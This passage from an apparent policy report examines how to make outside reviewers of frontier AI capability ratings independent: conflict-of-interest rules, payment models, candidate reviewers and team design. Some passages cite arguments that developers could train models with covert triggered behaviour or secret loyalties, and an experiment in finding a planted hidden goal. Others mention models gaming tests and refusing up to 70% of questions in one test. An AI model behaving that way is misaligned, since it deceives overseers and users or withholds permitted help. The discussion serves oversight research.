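Both measures shrink an already small pool of reviewers. If a lead could review a developer for one year and then had to wait two, the field would need three leads for every post. A long cooling-off period also makes former employees much less useful, because someone who left two years ago has never worked on the developer's current models. Six months or a year seems a reasonable compromise for leads, with a longer wait for adjudicators, whose technical experience doesn't need to be as recent.

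### Dependence on developers

Anthropic's policy warns against using teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this a weak test, since a firm that earned 90% of its revenue from frontier developers and 10% from banks would seem to pass.

Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid material dependence on any single client. Other industries often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay equally, a firm needs at least seven to stay below 15% for each. Five such firms would need 35 contracts between them, so ten developers would each have to hire three or four firms. They recognise this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could also work for other kinds of clients.

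AEF-1, Brundage and colleagues, and the Illinois act all forbid payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's section on external review doesn't mention payment, so a reviewer could get a fee, free computing or nothing.

SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of their assessments and does other assessments without funding. It discloses which assessments were funded, so outsiders could eventually compare the two groups of reports. The comparison would only be suggestive, since SecureBio decides when to ask for money.

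A developer that controls the record also has power over its reviewer. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. In Illinois, the developer redacts the audit report and sends the state the redacted version. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

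Illinois also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that some such limits are necessary, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. An auditor who has to leave all notes behind would struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

### Ten candidates

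Suppose Anthropic needs someone to lead a review of its next model, and ten competent people or organisations apply, each independently rather than as an employee of a larger audit firm. The table shows which of them could lead the review under the independence rules alone. "Yes" includes candidates who would first have to disclose a conflict. The column for Brundage and colleagues assumes a one-year cooling-off period, and the AEF-1 column is based on SecureBio's description of AEF-1.

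| Candidate | Anthropic | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee with $4 million in Anthropic shares | No | Yes | Specialist only | No |
| Former employee who left six months ago, sold all shares and still has close friends there | Yes | Yes | Specialist only | Yes |
| Professor who uses free Anthropic credits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit evaluator whose largest donor owns Anthropic shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
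| Testing firm with 40% of its revenue from Anthropic and the rest from other frontier developers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security engineer whose sister works at Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher with $4 million in OpenAI shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virologist whose pension fund owns some Anthropic shares | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Academic who has publicly called the model too dangerous to release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
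| Consultant who gets a bonus for a favourable finding | No | No | No | No |
| **Candidates who could lead** | **5, perhaps 6** | **9** | **6** | **7, perhaps 8** |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, an AEF-1 evaluator might decide that 40% of a firm's revenue amounts to financial control, and Anthropic might decide that free credits are a financial interest. Every candidate has a conflict by design, so the totals don't estimate what share of real experts would qualify.

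Only four candidates clearly pass all four sets of rules. The professor needs Anthropic's goodwill, the nonprofit evaluator needs a donor whose wealth depends partly on Anthropic, the researcher owns shares in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and the academic has already announced a conclusion. Any of them could make a good counter-expert, but none should adjudicate.

The academic's case is the oddest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. That is true of private beliefs, but public statements about the model under review are easy to find, so a panel that decides disputes could exclude anyone who has made one.

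The virologist shows the opposite problem, because Anthropic's ban on any financial interest, read literally, would exclude someone with a very small stake. If the virologist's pension fund is worth $500,000 and has 1% of its money in Anthropic, the stake is $5,000, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost the virologist $250. The same fall would cost the former employee with shares $200,000. The ban would also admit someone with a $4 million stake in OpenAI. A better rule would ignore stakes below perhaps $10,000 and make reviewers disclose larger ones in rival developers.

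The main advantage of Brundage and colleagues' approach is that both former employees could serve as specialists. They probably know more than the other candidates about how Anthropic's models behave. Including them, eight of the ten candidates could take part in some role.

All these rules depend on honest disclosure. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Illinois requires the audit report to name everyone who worked on it, which at least gives outsiders a starting point for checks.

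### When the developer chooses and pays

A reviewer with no shares in the company and no friends there may still want to be hired again. Under Anthropic's policy, the company selects reviewers after consulting its board, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve them. This is a real check because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they can only accept or refuse the reviewers Anthropic proposes.

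Under Illinois's AI safety law, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act has no comparable penalty for choosing the most lenient qualified auditor.

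AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews several laws and bills that rely on private verifiers, and objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help companies in court. A similar bill in California failed this session.

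Licensing can keep incompetent firms out, but developers can still choose among the licensed ones. If one of Connecticut's five licensed firms were lenient, every developer could hire it.

Auditee-pays, in which the developer pays its own reviewer, is fast, needs no new institution and lets the developer vet the people who will see its secrets. Its main weakness is that the reviewer may hope for another contract, and a ban on payment by results doesn't remove that incentive. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" and wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but their paper doesn't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence about how well they work. That deadline is less than a month away, and Illinois has written auditee-pays into law.

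*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends making companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. It also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The second rule would help under any payment model, including the present one.

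### A shared fund or a lottery

A levy could let developers fund assessments without choosing the assessors. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for financial audits.

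If four companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $120 million a year. That would support about 260 people at AVERI's planned cost of about $460,000 per person. This matches the higher of the two earlier estimates of how many testers the world needs, so money is not the obstacle.

The fund's main weakness is that whoever runs it becomes every evaluator's most important customer. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, but they would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help start it. If contributions were voluntary, any of the four companies could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget.

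A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. The fees don't pay for audits, but legislators could extend them to do so.

A fund could also assign evaluators at random. The researchers did this in Gujarat as part of the package that sharply reduced false pollution reports. An evaluator couldn't then lose the next assignment for writing a harsh report, because nobody would choose who got it. The developer would still have to give access to whoever was drawn, so evaluators would need security checks in advance.

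A lottery's main weakness is that it depends on the quality of the list. Suppose only three teams can run a serious cyberattack evaluation, and one is much worse than the others. When a model needed a strong team, the lottery would pick the weak one a third of the time. Drawing two teams would guarantee at least one strong team, but it would double the cost and leave only one team in reserve. Random assignment will work better when more teams exist, and it may already be practical for biology, where the pool is larger.

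### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk must pay claims with its own money, while a verifier hired by the developer may lose only some of its reputation. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to commission honest assessments. Brundage and colleagues also call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning natural clients for auditors.

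Two of that paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that helps fund AVERI, Brundage's organisation. The paper's own rules would require auditors to disclose this sort of tie. The tie doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper recommends only more research on payment models.

The main weakness of insurance is that an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and each year has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't spend $2 million on it.

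Insurers should be much better at judging smaller, more frequent losses, such as a break-in at another company during a test, because they can learn from claims and a typical loss would be below the limit. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but warn that AI's risks could be systemic and global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurance also gives nobody a reason to check whether a developer has exaggerated a model's abilities, unless the exaggeration leads to a claim.

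### Government contracts

A government can employ testers itself, as the UK does, or hire private evaluators. It can clear people to see secret information about weapons and, if legislators allow it, legally require developers to give access. Evaluators it pays also don't need developers' money.

The main weakness is that evaluators then depend on a government with its own interests. It may buy the developer's products, want its own country's companies to win, or change its AI policy after an election. Even if an agency puts no pressure on its evaluators, they could guess which finding it would welcome. A multi-year contract that the agency can't cancel because of a finding would help, as would a right to publish after a fixed delay.

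Government payment seems to suit adjudicators best. They are few, so the cost would be small, and their decisions need public authority. A developer or minister would also find it harder to influence a panel with fixed terms and its own budget than a testing firm that needs a new contract every year.

### Paying for the other side's experts

California's system for utility cases pays people to argue against the company, whereas the arrangements so far pay for a tester, an auditor or an adjudicator. When an electricity or gas company asks the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve higher prices, consumer groups can take part in the case and hire expert witnesses. Under the Public Utilities Code, they can then claim reasonable costs, including fees for lawyers and experts.

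A group must tell the commission early in the case that it plans to claim compensation. It must also show that taking part without it would be a significant financial hardship, and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. It can qualify even if the commission adopted only some of its arguments. The utility usually pays the award and recovers the money through customers' bills.

The company therefore funds its opponents but can't choose them, and the commission decides how much they are paid. The groups can be openly partisan because the commission hears both sides. A counter-expert in AI would need a similar arrangement.

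The main weakness is that the money comes late and isn't guaranteed. A group that spent $60,000 on experts to challenge a capability rating, with a 60% chance of recovering it, would lose $24,000 on average. California caps awards at market rates, so groups can't make up for failed claims by charging more in successful ones. A group without donors or savings couldn't sustain those losses for long.

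The condition could also discourage unpopular objections. A group that needs the money has a reason to make arguments the commission is likely to accept. In AI, the most valuable objection may be one that nobody else finds plausible yet.

A version for AI could pay half the agreed fee in advance. The adjudicator would release the rest if the objection was competent and addressed something that could have changed the rating, whether or not the objection succeeded. A legislature or the developers would first have to create a proceeding in which outsiders could formally contest a rating. Without one, critics like those who disputed GPT-5.6's rating have no decision to contribute to and no one to pay them for their work.

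## Who could serve as an opposing reviewer

A formal proceeding would still need qualified people to take part. For each kind of candidate, the main questions are whether they know enough, what they stand to gain or lose, whom they depend on, and whether they are allowed to speak freely.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best-equipped tester outside the developers. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI. The institute designs its own cyberattack simulations, can afford large token budgets, and doesn't need developers' money.

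But the institute belongs to a government department, and ministers decide what it works on. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on free speech. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and it signed one with OpenAI that July. The government therefore wants good relations with companies whose models the institute tests. The institute also gets unreleased models by agreement with the developers, though a developer would probably be more reluctant to refuse a government than to refuse METR. There is no public evidence that ministers have changed a finding.

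Political control has done much more harm in the United States. In June 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, presented plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would serve as industry's main point of contact in the government (NIST, 2025). That role gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, lost the post of director within days of getting it. Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked there. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said only that the department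 had decided to go in a different direction.

If the Post was right, the White House was stricter with Burns than Anthropic is with its own reviewers, since Anthropic's rules don't exclude a former employee who has sold all their shares. Strictness is defensible here, because the director supervises tests of every developer and Burns had just left one. But someone else could have signed off on the tests of Anthropic's models, and the centre would have kept a director who knew from experience how such models behave.

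Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Fall knew how government science works and had no obvious tie to a frontier developer, but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department about public reports that the White House had ousted both directors.

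By then the centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop, and asked the administration to let it publish as much as possible. Earlier that month, an executive order had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

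In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said that the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

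They may be right about the money, but a counter-expert needs to see results. It is reasonable to keep a working exploit secret, but much less reasonable to withhold a simple statement of whether a model crossed a threshold. If the centre concluded that a developer had rated a model too low, the public might never hear about it.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that executive agencies won't look for bias in the executive branch's own favour. A developer could train a model to have a political slant, to act covertly when triggered, or to secretly serve a particular person or institution. The Commerce Department and the NSA have good reason to catch a model that secretly serves its developer or a foreign power, but not one that serves the president.

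The executive branch also has ways to get such a model. The Pentagon signed agreements with four developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A developer might provide one unasked if it thought a friendlier model would win the next contract.

Dillingham and colleagues argue from incentives and give no example of a model secretly loyal to the government. Their reasoning about incentives seems sound, and it applies to capability ratings too. An administration that wants to use a model for its own hacking, or wants an American company to stay ahead of China, has a reason to avoid a rating that would delay the model.

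Their remedies are less convincing. They want Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, but Congress closed that office in 1995 by defunding it. In the meantime, they want independent researchers to audit public models. Yet they also cite an experiment in which several teams tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams that succeeded had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while the team that could only put questions to the model failed. Most outside researchers would also be limited to asking questions.

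### Europe's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of interests. Anthropic's rules cover only ties to Anthropic, whereas a contract with OpenAI or even a small AI start-up could disqualify someone from the panel. The Act's criteria for members don't mention donors or friendships.

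The panel can also act without a developer's invitation. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at the European level, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and appoint panel members to help. METR has no comparable power over any developer.

The panel may not know enough to use this power well. The Act requires fair representation by gender and geography, which makes sense for a public body but doesn't help it find skills that are concentrated in San Francisco and London. Most members presumably have other jobs, and few will have worked with an unreleased model. But the panel's size makes it a useful source of adjudicators, because a dozen members could step aside from a dispute and still leave 48 from whom to pick three.

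The Commission still makes the decision. Members have to protect confidential information, so a member who thought the Commission had got a rating wrong could not simply publish the evidence.

### Former staff

Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and became prominent critics of how developers check their own work.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that he wanted to be less biased and freer to publish. He also disclosed that OpenAI had offered funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project, and that he had not yet decided whether to accept. AVERI, which he went on to found, takes free model access from developers but no cash. Brundage told Kahn that without outside pressure, the companies "kind of write their own rules". Kahn's article lists AVERI's donors but does not cover whether Brundage still owns OpenAI shares. Readers would need to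 know this before relying on him as a reviewer of OpenAI, and a public register of interests would show it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The company later promised not to cancel vested equity, so he should have been able to keep both his shares and his freedom to criticise. He would then still have a financial stake in OpenAI, but few people have given better evidence that money doesn't determine what they say.

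Kokotajlo's prior commitment is a bigger issue. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and one of its two endings is human extinction. Kokotajlo could still be an excellent counter-expert in a dispute about whether a model can automate research, but adjudicating that dispute would mean ruling on a question Kokotajlo had already answered in public.

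Neither would be an obvious choice as a tester. Brundage worked on policy and Kokotajlo on governance and forecasting, and both left well before OpenAI released any of the models in the July 2026 dispute. They know how the company makes decisions, which helps them spot a gap between a framework and a rating. Finding a better scaffold for Sol would take an engineer who had left more recently, and that person would be more likely to have close friends on the team and shares they couldn't yet sell.

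### Rival developers

Competitors have the skills and computing power that most outsiders lack. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published their results together in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests related to biological weapons. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The refusals kept them from making many false statements but also made them less useful. Each company published findings that embarrassed the other and some that embarrassed itself.

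It was still far from a review of a capability rating. The companies mostly studied what the models were inclined to do rather than the most they could do, and neither tested the other's unreleased models. Both also knew they were about to publish reports on each other's products, which gave them a good reason to soften their criticism.

Commercial conflict can also end such an arrangement. Around the time the two companies published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

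A rival that reviewed a dangerous-capability rating would have mixed motives. It would gain if a competitor had to delay a model, so it would look hard for a missed exploit or a faulty grader. But any precedent would also apply to its own models. Anthropic would have little reason to argue for a broad reading of "Critical" if its own next model might meet the same definition. Rivals are therefore likely to be better at finding flaws in a competitor's tests than at challenging a lax threshold. The drug advisers with ties to competitors tended to vote for the drug, which is a reason to take the risk of leniency seriously.

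### University researchers

Professors with permanent posts can criticise a developer without risking their salaries, but many have ties to developers. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for developers. He could hardly serve as an outside reviewer of OpenAI, though he may be an excellent overseer for it.

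Grants are a more common tie. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI, including awards of $100,000 to $2 million for university laboratories and other researchers. At a small laboratory, $2 million could pay several people for years. A pending application to OpenAI matters much more than a grant that has ended.

Developers also give researchers credits for using their models, but often in small amounts. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per researcher. If a model costs $5 per million tokens and each attempt at a cyber challenge uses 100 million tokens, $1,000 pays for two attempts. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges, and one attempt at each would cost $98,500 at the same rate. A well-funded laboratory could pay that once, but not for every major release.

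Researchers need an account to test public models, but they don't usually need the developer's permission to publish. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend or sue researchers who test their products in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend such "targeted safe harbors", provided that the people who use them follow good practice.

University researchers are often strongest on questions that don't require a new model, such as whether a grader measures the right thing or a sample is large enough. An academic who has no money from any developer could also make a good adjudicator, but describing someone as an "independent professor" doesn't establish that they have none.

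### Scientists from the affected field

Cryptography has many experts who have never worked for a frontier developer, and in November 2026 some of them had to assess an AI company's claims at short notice. Unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Anthropic shared this and related results privately with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

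The attack works on certain lattices, mathematical structures that underlie two current US encryption standards. CIRG concluded that using it to break those standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical.

An outsider could easily have misjudged this. CIRG gives the attack's running time, in the simplest case, as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component of the lattice (256 in both standards). Someone who ignored the hidden constants and took logarithms to base 2 would get 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps, which ordinary computers could feasibly perform. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of the standards. The attack's advantage also depends on making each component larger, and the standards gain strength by adding components instead.

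Members of the field had already shown they were willing to question the importance of an AI company's results. In July Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, who later joined CIRG, blogged about Anthropic's attack on AES, a cipher in use since 2001. His post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack was on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher has at least ten, and calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013.

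A day after the November results were published, Ryan (2026) gave a second opinion for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreeing that no practical attack existed. Ryan's advice differed slightly from CIRG's. Ryan told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, while CIRG recommended the highest security level each application could support. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praised the group but noted the irony that news of its creation had fed rumours of a catastrophe.

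CIRG's independence is good but not perfect. Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic, though Weis later stressed that it was not an Anthropic group. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG's website didn't explain how the group would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The site lists 21 members and their affiliations, mostly universities, but not their financial interests. One member also works with the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies.

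Some members have a stake in the encryption itself. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards the attack concerned. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan helped design FrodoKEM, an alternative that uses unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's attack doesn't affect. If the standards were broken, Lyubashevsky's reputation would suffer and Peikert's design would look better. It would be silly to exclude either, because they are among the people who understand the problem best, and including both is a reasonable safeguard. But the group should disclose such interests next to its conclusions.

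CIRG also had an easier job than someone contesting a capability rating, because it had a written result to examine and was judging only what that result meant for encryption. To judge how good Claude is at cryptography, it would have needed to know how many problems the models had failed to solve and how much computing they had used. CIRG asked AI developers to start sharing this sort of information, including what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into each.

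The cryptographers used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost, but didn't name the models in their statement. If one was Claude, they relied partly on Anthropic's product to assess Anthropic's claim. That is tolerable when people can check the calculation, but reviewers should say which models they used.

### Critics and campaign groups

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. CAIS also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Within a week, CAIS had counted over 1,000 signatures. The signers included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist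 Steven Pinker.

The number of signatures does little to show whether the charge is true, since few signatories can have examined Anthropic's internal evidence. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of its policy, and the company can answer in public. The statement did not challenge a capability rating, though, and "not safe" is too broad for an adjudicator to test the way they could test a claim about exploits.

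CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has ties to Anthropic's competitors. He has publicly disclosed that he became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no equity, and an adviser to Scale AI in 2024, also for one dollar. Meta bought a stake in Scale AI the following year. Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan with Kolter and others, but announced in 2024 that he was giving up his shares.

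These arrangements leave Hendrycks with little or no publicly known financial stake, but they don't remove personal loyalty or the wish to keep an adviser's influence over a company. The ties matter little if CAIS applies the same standards to xAI and Meta as to Anthropic, and comparing how it treats the three companies would be a fair check.

CAIS also has more technical skill than a typical campaign group. It has helped build widely used tests of AI models, including Humanity's Last Exam, which it made with Scale. Such a group could propose a test that a developer had left out, and someone with no position on the developer could run it.

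### Court experts

Litigants already pay experts to disagree about AI in court. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing AI company, accused co-founder Sam Altman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, at $5,000 an hour, ABC News reported. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* reports that the full rate covered up to 40 hours of preparation, after which it fell to $1,500, and that Russell expected about $235,000 in total. On those terms, a 160-hour review would cost $380,000.

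Russell had warned about advanced AI for years before the trial, so the money is unlikely to have created his opinion. Musk's lawyers could choose a distinguished scientist who already held a view that helped their case. The forensic experiments suggest that being hired may also have moved Russell's views somewhat without his noticing. A court has ways of coping with this, because the fee becomes public and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine the witness and call their own expert.

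But the judge decides which questions matter. In this trial, the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, because the case was about promises and the control of a company. Russell testified that a "winner take all" race threatened humanity, and eWeek noted that his testimony didn't answer the central legal question.

A case about a capability rating would be more useful. If California's attorney general sued a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the state could demand internal test records that no outside critic can get, such as the missing curve for VulnLMP. Both sides would hire experts to interpret the records. The court might keep them secret, and the case would probably end long after the model was obsolete, but it would produce a ruling on what a threshold means.

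### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Knowledge | What they could gain or lose | Whom they depend on | Freedom to speak | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong and recent | Little directly | Ministers, and developers for access | Fair | Tester |
| US government centre | Uncertain after departures | Little directly | White House, and developers for access | Poor while it doesn't publish | Tester, if it can publish again |
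| EU scientific panel | Broad, but probably thin on new models | Little, with public declarations | European Commission | Limited by confidentiality | Adjudicator |
| METR and Apollo Research | Strong and recent | Future access or fees | Developers, and METR's donors | Limited by contracts | Tester |
| Former developer staff | Strong at first, then ages quickly | Often shares | Former colleagues, donors | Good, except for company secrets | Counter-expert |
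| Rival developers | Excellent | A competitor's delay, or a precedent that binds them too | The other company's restraint | Limited by contracts and fear of retaliation | Counter-expert |
| University researchers | Strong on methods | Grants and credits | Funders, and developers for accounts | Good for public models | Counter-expert or adjudicator |
| Scientists from the affected field | Excellent on their subject | Their own designs and reputations | Usually not AI developers | Good | Adjudicator or specialist |
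| Campaign groups | Uneven | Reputation and donations | Donors and supporters | Excellent | Counter-expert |
| Court experts | Varies | Fee and future cases | The side that hires them | Limited to the questions in the case | Counter-expert |

These are typical cases, and individuals can differ a lot from them. A security engineer who left OpenAI in October and sold all their equity would be a better tester than many people at an official institute.

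Testing is the hardest job to fill, and the main candidates are the UK institute and a few specialised evaluators. The pool of possible counter-experts is much larger, because a conflict of interest needn't disqualify someone. Critics, rivals and former staff each have a motive to look for different mistakes.

The best adjudicators without conflicts of interest seem to be scientists from neighbouring fields, such as cryptography or aviation safety, and members of a body like the EU panel. The institute that ran the tests shouldn't adjudicate, because it would be judging its own work.

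### A mixed team

For a dispute like the one over Sol, a team of four counter-experts might work well:

- An engineer who recently left OpenAI and has sold all their shares knows which set-ups bring out the most from its models. This person may go easy on old friends and can't reveal company secrets.
- A security researcher from outside the AI industry can judge how severe a flaw is and whether a target counts as well defended, but may not know when a model has gamed a test.
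- A university statistician can check the graders, the sample sizes and the treatment of refusals, but probably hasn't used the newest models.
- A campaigner such as Tyler Johnston knows the text of the framework and has no wish to please OpenAI, but may exaggerate.

The engineer should first list the scaffolds and budgets worth trying, before seeing OpenAI's results, to make it less likely that they leave some out from loyalty to friends. The UK institute could then run those set-ups and pass the results to the security researcher, who would grade each flaw without knowing which model had found it. The statistician would check the totals, and the campaigner would use them to argue that Sol met the definition. OpenAI would reply, and three adjudicators would decide. Each member of the team should sign their own part and be free to publish a dissent.

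The team is worth more than its best member only if its members notice different things. Suppose the system card contains a serious mistake, and that the engineer has a 50% chance of finding it, the security researcher 40%, the statistician 30% and the campaigner 20%. If their chances are independent, the team's chance of finding it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

If the other three noticed only mistakes that the engineer also noticed, the figure would stay at 50%. Four people who trained together, have the same donor and expect the same future would probably be closer to 50%. For the same reason, a qualified sceptic would be a better choice than the campaigner when the complaint is that a developer has exaggerated a model's abilities.

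However well its members complement each other, the team can't make OpenAI hand over an unreleased model or a missing test record, or be sure that the records it does receive are complete. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level would let reviewers rule out serious deception, and it isn't yet feasible. For now, the team would have to list what it had taken on trust, so that the adjudicators could decide how much of OpenAI's case depended on it.
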